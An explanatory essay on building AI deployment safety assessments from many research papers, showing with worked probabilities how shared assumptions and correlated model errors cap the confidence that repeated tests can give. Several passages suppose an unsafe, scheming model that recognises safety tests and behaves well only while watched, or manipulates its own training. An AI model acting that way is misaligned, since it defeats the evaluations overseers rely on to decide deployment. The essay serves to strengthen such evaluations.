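A developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs an overall safety assessment based on all the evidence. People would produce the first assessments, perhaps even from a survey of research staff, as Bowkis and colleagues mention. Later, AI agents would do more of this work, and each generation would help assess the next, so one bad assessment could undermine all those that follow.

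### Why sound papers can add up to a wrong answer

Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, and each finding has a 10% chance of being misleading. Someone who treats the papers as independent will put the chance that all ten are misleading at one in ten billion.

But the ten papers may rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If all ten findings depend on this idea, and it has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that all ten are misleading. Each paper's stated uncertainty is correct, and the error comes from multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent.

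Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of shared error. First, agents with the same weights and training tend to make the same mistakes, and those trained with the same reward model (a program that scores answers during training) pick up its biases. Second, human reviewers have biases in common. Third, papers often share assumptions, methods and concepts. Human research also has the last two problems, but agents add the first and can produce far more papers, so somebody has to trace many more connections between them.

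Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal how their errors are connected. Suppose three papers are each as likely to be wrong as right, and the number of wrong ones is always zero or two. If a reader learns that one paper is wrong, each of the others is still as likely to be wrong as right, but a reader who knows whether two of them are wrong can work out whether the third is.

The connections can also change suddenly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used data from years of mostly rising house prices to estimate how often mortgages would default together. When prices fell, far more borrowers defaulted at once than the banks had estimated. Bowkis and colleagues worry that something similar could happen if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, because every paper that assumed models couldn't do this would fail at the same time.

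### Ten tests with one shared assumption

Suppose a safe model passes each of ten tests with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. If the tests are independent, the likelihood ratio for all ten passes together is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and someone who started at even odds should be 99.998% confident that the model is safe.

Now suppose all the tests assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that it can. In that case, an unsafe model behaves well during tests and passes as often as a safe one. The probability of ten passes is

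- for a safe model: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349
- for an unsafe model: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.035

The likelihood ratio is only about 10, so even odds become 91%. Almost all of the 0.035 comes from the second term, where the assumption is false. If q is the probability that the assumption is false, the ratio after n passes is

1 / (q + (1 − q) / 3ⁿ)

which can never exceed 1/q, however many tests the model passes.

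| Tests passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared assumption | Chance of safety with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 2 | 9 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 | 88% |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 | 91% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 | 91% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 10.0 | 91% |

An eleventh test of the same kind would add almost no evidence. Passing a test that has the same pass rates but doesn't depend on the assumption, perhaps because it examines the model's internal workings, would triple the ratio from 10 to 30 and raise the chance that the model is safe to 97%.

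The developer could also have split the original ten tests so that five relied on each of two assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false. If all ten tests passed, the ratio would be 9.6 × 9.6, or about 93, giving a 99% chance of safety. This works only if the two assumptions are unlikely to be false together. If there is a 5% chance that both are false, no number of these tests can raise the ratio above 20.

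Researchers could also raise the ceiling by checking the assumption itself. They could train a model to misbehave only when it thinks nobody is testing it, then see whether the ten tests catch it. If the result lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100. Someone would still have to judge whether a model trained this way resembles the one the developer wants to release.

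A perfect record can even count against a model. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) applies the same mathematics to police line-ups. In its example, a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, and witnesses in a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls, because a long run of agreement is more typical of a biased line-up than a fair one.

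A longer run of perfect safety test results could be evidence that a model is unsafe. This can happen if an unsafe model that recognises the tests passes each one 99% of the time, while a safe model makes honest mistakes and passes 90% of the time. If the chance before testing that the model is unsafe and recognises the tests is 10%, ten passes out of ten would favour safety by about 3.5 to 1, but thirty out of thirty would favour the unsafe explanation by nearly 2 to 1.

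### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they get more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

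Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers tempt people too, and if the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

Shared errors greatly reduce the benefit of asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

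The results for code are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems. Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Programs by the same model failed together more often than programs by different models, and changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. This suggests that ten copies of one agent with different instructions are a poor substitute for ten independent researchers.

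A standard formula converts correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give it as

equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

for k sources whose errors all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.52 between five models that classified software. Together they were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, and by this formula even a thousand such models would be worth fewer than two. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result, that adding equally correlated models does not necessarily drive the probability of error to zero.

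These studies used questions and programs with known answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written alignment papers share an error, and errors in those papers could be more or less correlated than the errors in these studies.

### Can an AI system allow for the overlap?

If agents assemble the safety assessment, they have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated within each source and told the models the exact figures, so there was always a correct answer to compare with the models' answers.

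Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as three independent reports when the correlation between their errors was zero, 1.7 when it was 0.3, and one when the reports were exact copies. The obvious instruction, to count each source only once, is therefore right only for copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in every case where the errors were independent, and their answers got worse because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

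A real assessment would be harder, because nobody can tell the agent how strongly two alignment papers are correlated. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models are more likely to adopt another system's error if they already find it plausible. An agent that reads papers by copies of itself would probably face this problem often.

### Belief networks

Engineers who write safety cases can model such connections with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows that show which facts influence which others. Someone fills in a table of probabilities for each node, and software calculates how a new observation changes the probabilities at the other nodes. In a network for the ten tests, two nodes would have arrows to every test result, one for whether the model is safe and one for whether it can recognise a test.

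*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) works through a network for ordinary software. An error in the specification can affect both the software and the "oracle" that decides whether it passed a test, so the tests may miss the fault. In the paper's example, faulty software passes 33% of the time. The rate falls to 13% if the developers start testing only after an assessment gives high confidence that the specification is testable. The network therefore helps show which extra check would be most useful.

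Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in this example were "plucked from the air", and they recommend trying a range of values to see which ones matter. A network also leaves out any assumption that nobody has noticed. Realistic tables are hard to fill in, because a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows, one for each combination. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which Bowkis and colleagues cite for this approach, Bloomfield and Rushby write that experts can seldom supply credible tables of this kind. They also describe a review of 12 methods for putting numbers on safety arguments, five of them based on belief networks, which found that all 12 could give implausible results.

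*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses belief networks to estimate how much AI increases the harm from cyberattacks. That is a different task from combining research papers, and there seems to be no published network that estimates whether a model is scheming.

Even simpler calculations show how hard it is to reach high confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. One argument from their study was that the developer would take a dangerous system out of service within a week. To do so, the developer would have to detect a new kind of attack (estimated at 48%), revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline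 (56%), and these estimates multiply to 22%.

### Different methods and different models

Safety engineers also try to support a claim with arguments that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) used a belief network to study how testing and mathematical verification combine. In a fairly plausible example, adding verification cut the remaining doubt to a third of its earlier level. But the paper found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable. This could happen, for example, if software is easier to verify against a faulty specification. Successful verification would then be a reason to suspect the specification, which the tests also depend on.

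Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report shows how the confidence gained from combining two arguments depends on their independence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis gives 90%, leaving doubts of 5% and 10%. If the two arguments are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence. They then suppose only 90% confidence that the arguments are independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. That is too pessimistic, because testing alone would still give 95% if the second argument added nothing. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

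To choose different methods, a developer has to know what each one assumes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven conditions under which they might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training, including learning from human feedback and weak-to-strong supervision, share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour through its internal representations, complement each other better. The only clear weakness they share is that a model may generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways, a problem that threatens six of the seven techniques.

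Dung and Mai based the table on argument, not experiments, and call it exploratory. It covers ways to make a model safe, while a safety assessment needs ways to find out whether the model is safe. A developer could still make the same kind of table for the evidence, with a row for each paper and a column for each assumption, marked where the paper relies on it. If one column were marked in nearly every row, the developer would know to look for a test that doesn't rely on that assumption.

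Using models from several developers is easier and helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it warns that having different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models and test on the same benchmarks. A developer should therefore measure how often the chosen models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

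### Condensing a body of research

A smaller set of papers would have fewer connections to trace. A developer could ask an agent to pick the most important ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this requires trusting the agent's choice. They suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what was learned from the whole collection, a process they call "compactification". A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

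This would need a large collection of papers with clearly stated conclusions, and a second agent that doesn't already know them. The score would also need a baseline, because if the second agent can predict 70% of the conclusions without reading anything, a score of 75% is only weak evidence that the new papers are useful. People would then check the short set closely, including the assumptions behind it.

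Bowkis and colleagues propose this only as future research, and nobody seems to have tried it on a body of alignment work. In the nearest test, described earlier, new agents largely matched a machine-learning result after reading a summary of at most 32 tokens. This shows that a few words can convey a successful method, but a safety assessment has to convey many findings and how they depend on one another.

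The score also rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not those papers are right. If all the originals assume that a model can't tell when it is being tested, a condensed version that makes the same assumption will predict their conclusions very well. The reviewers would be more likely to spot the assumption in five papers than in five thousand, but only if the agent states it openly.
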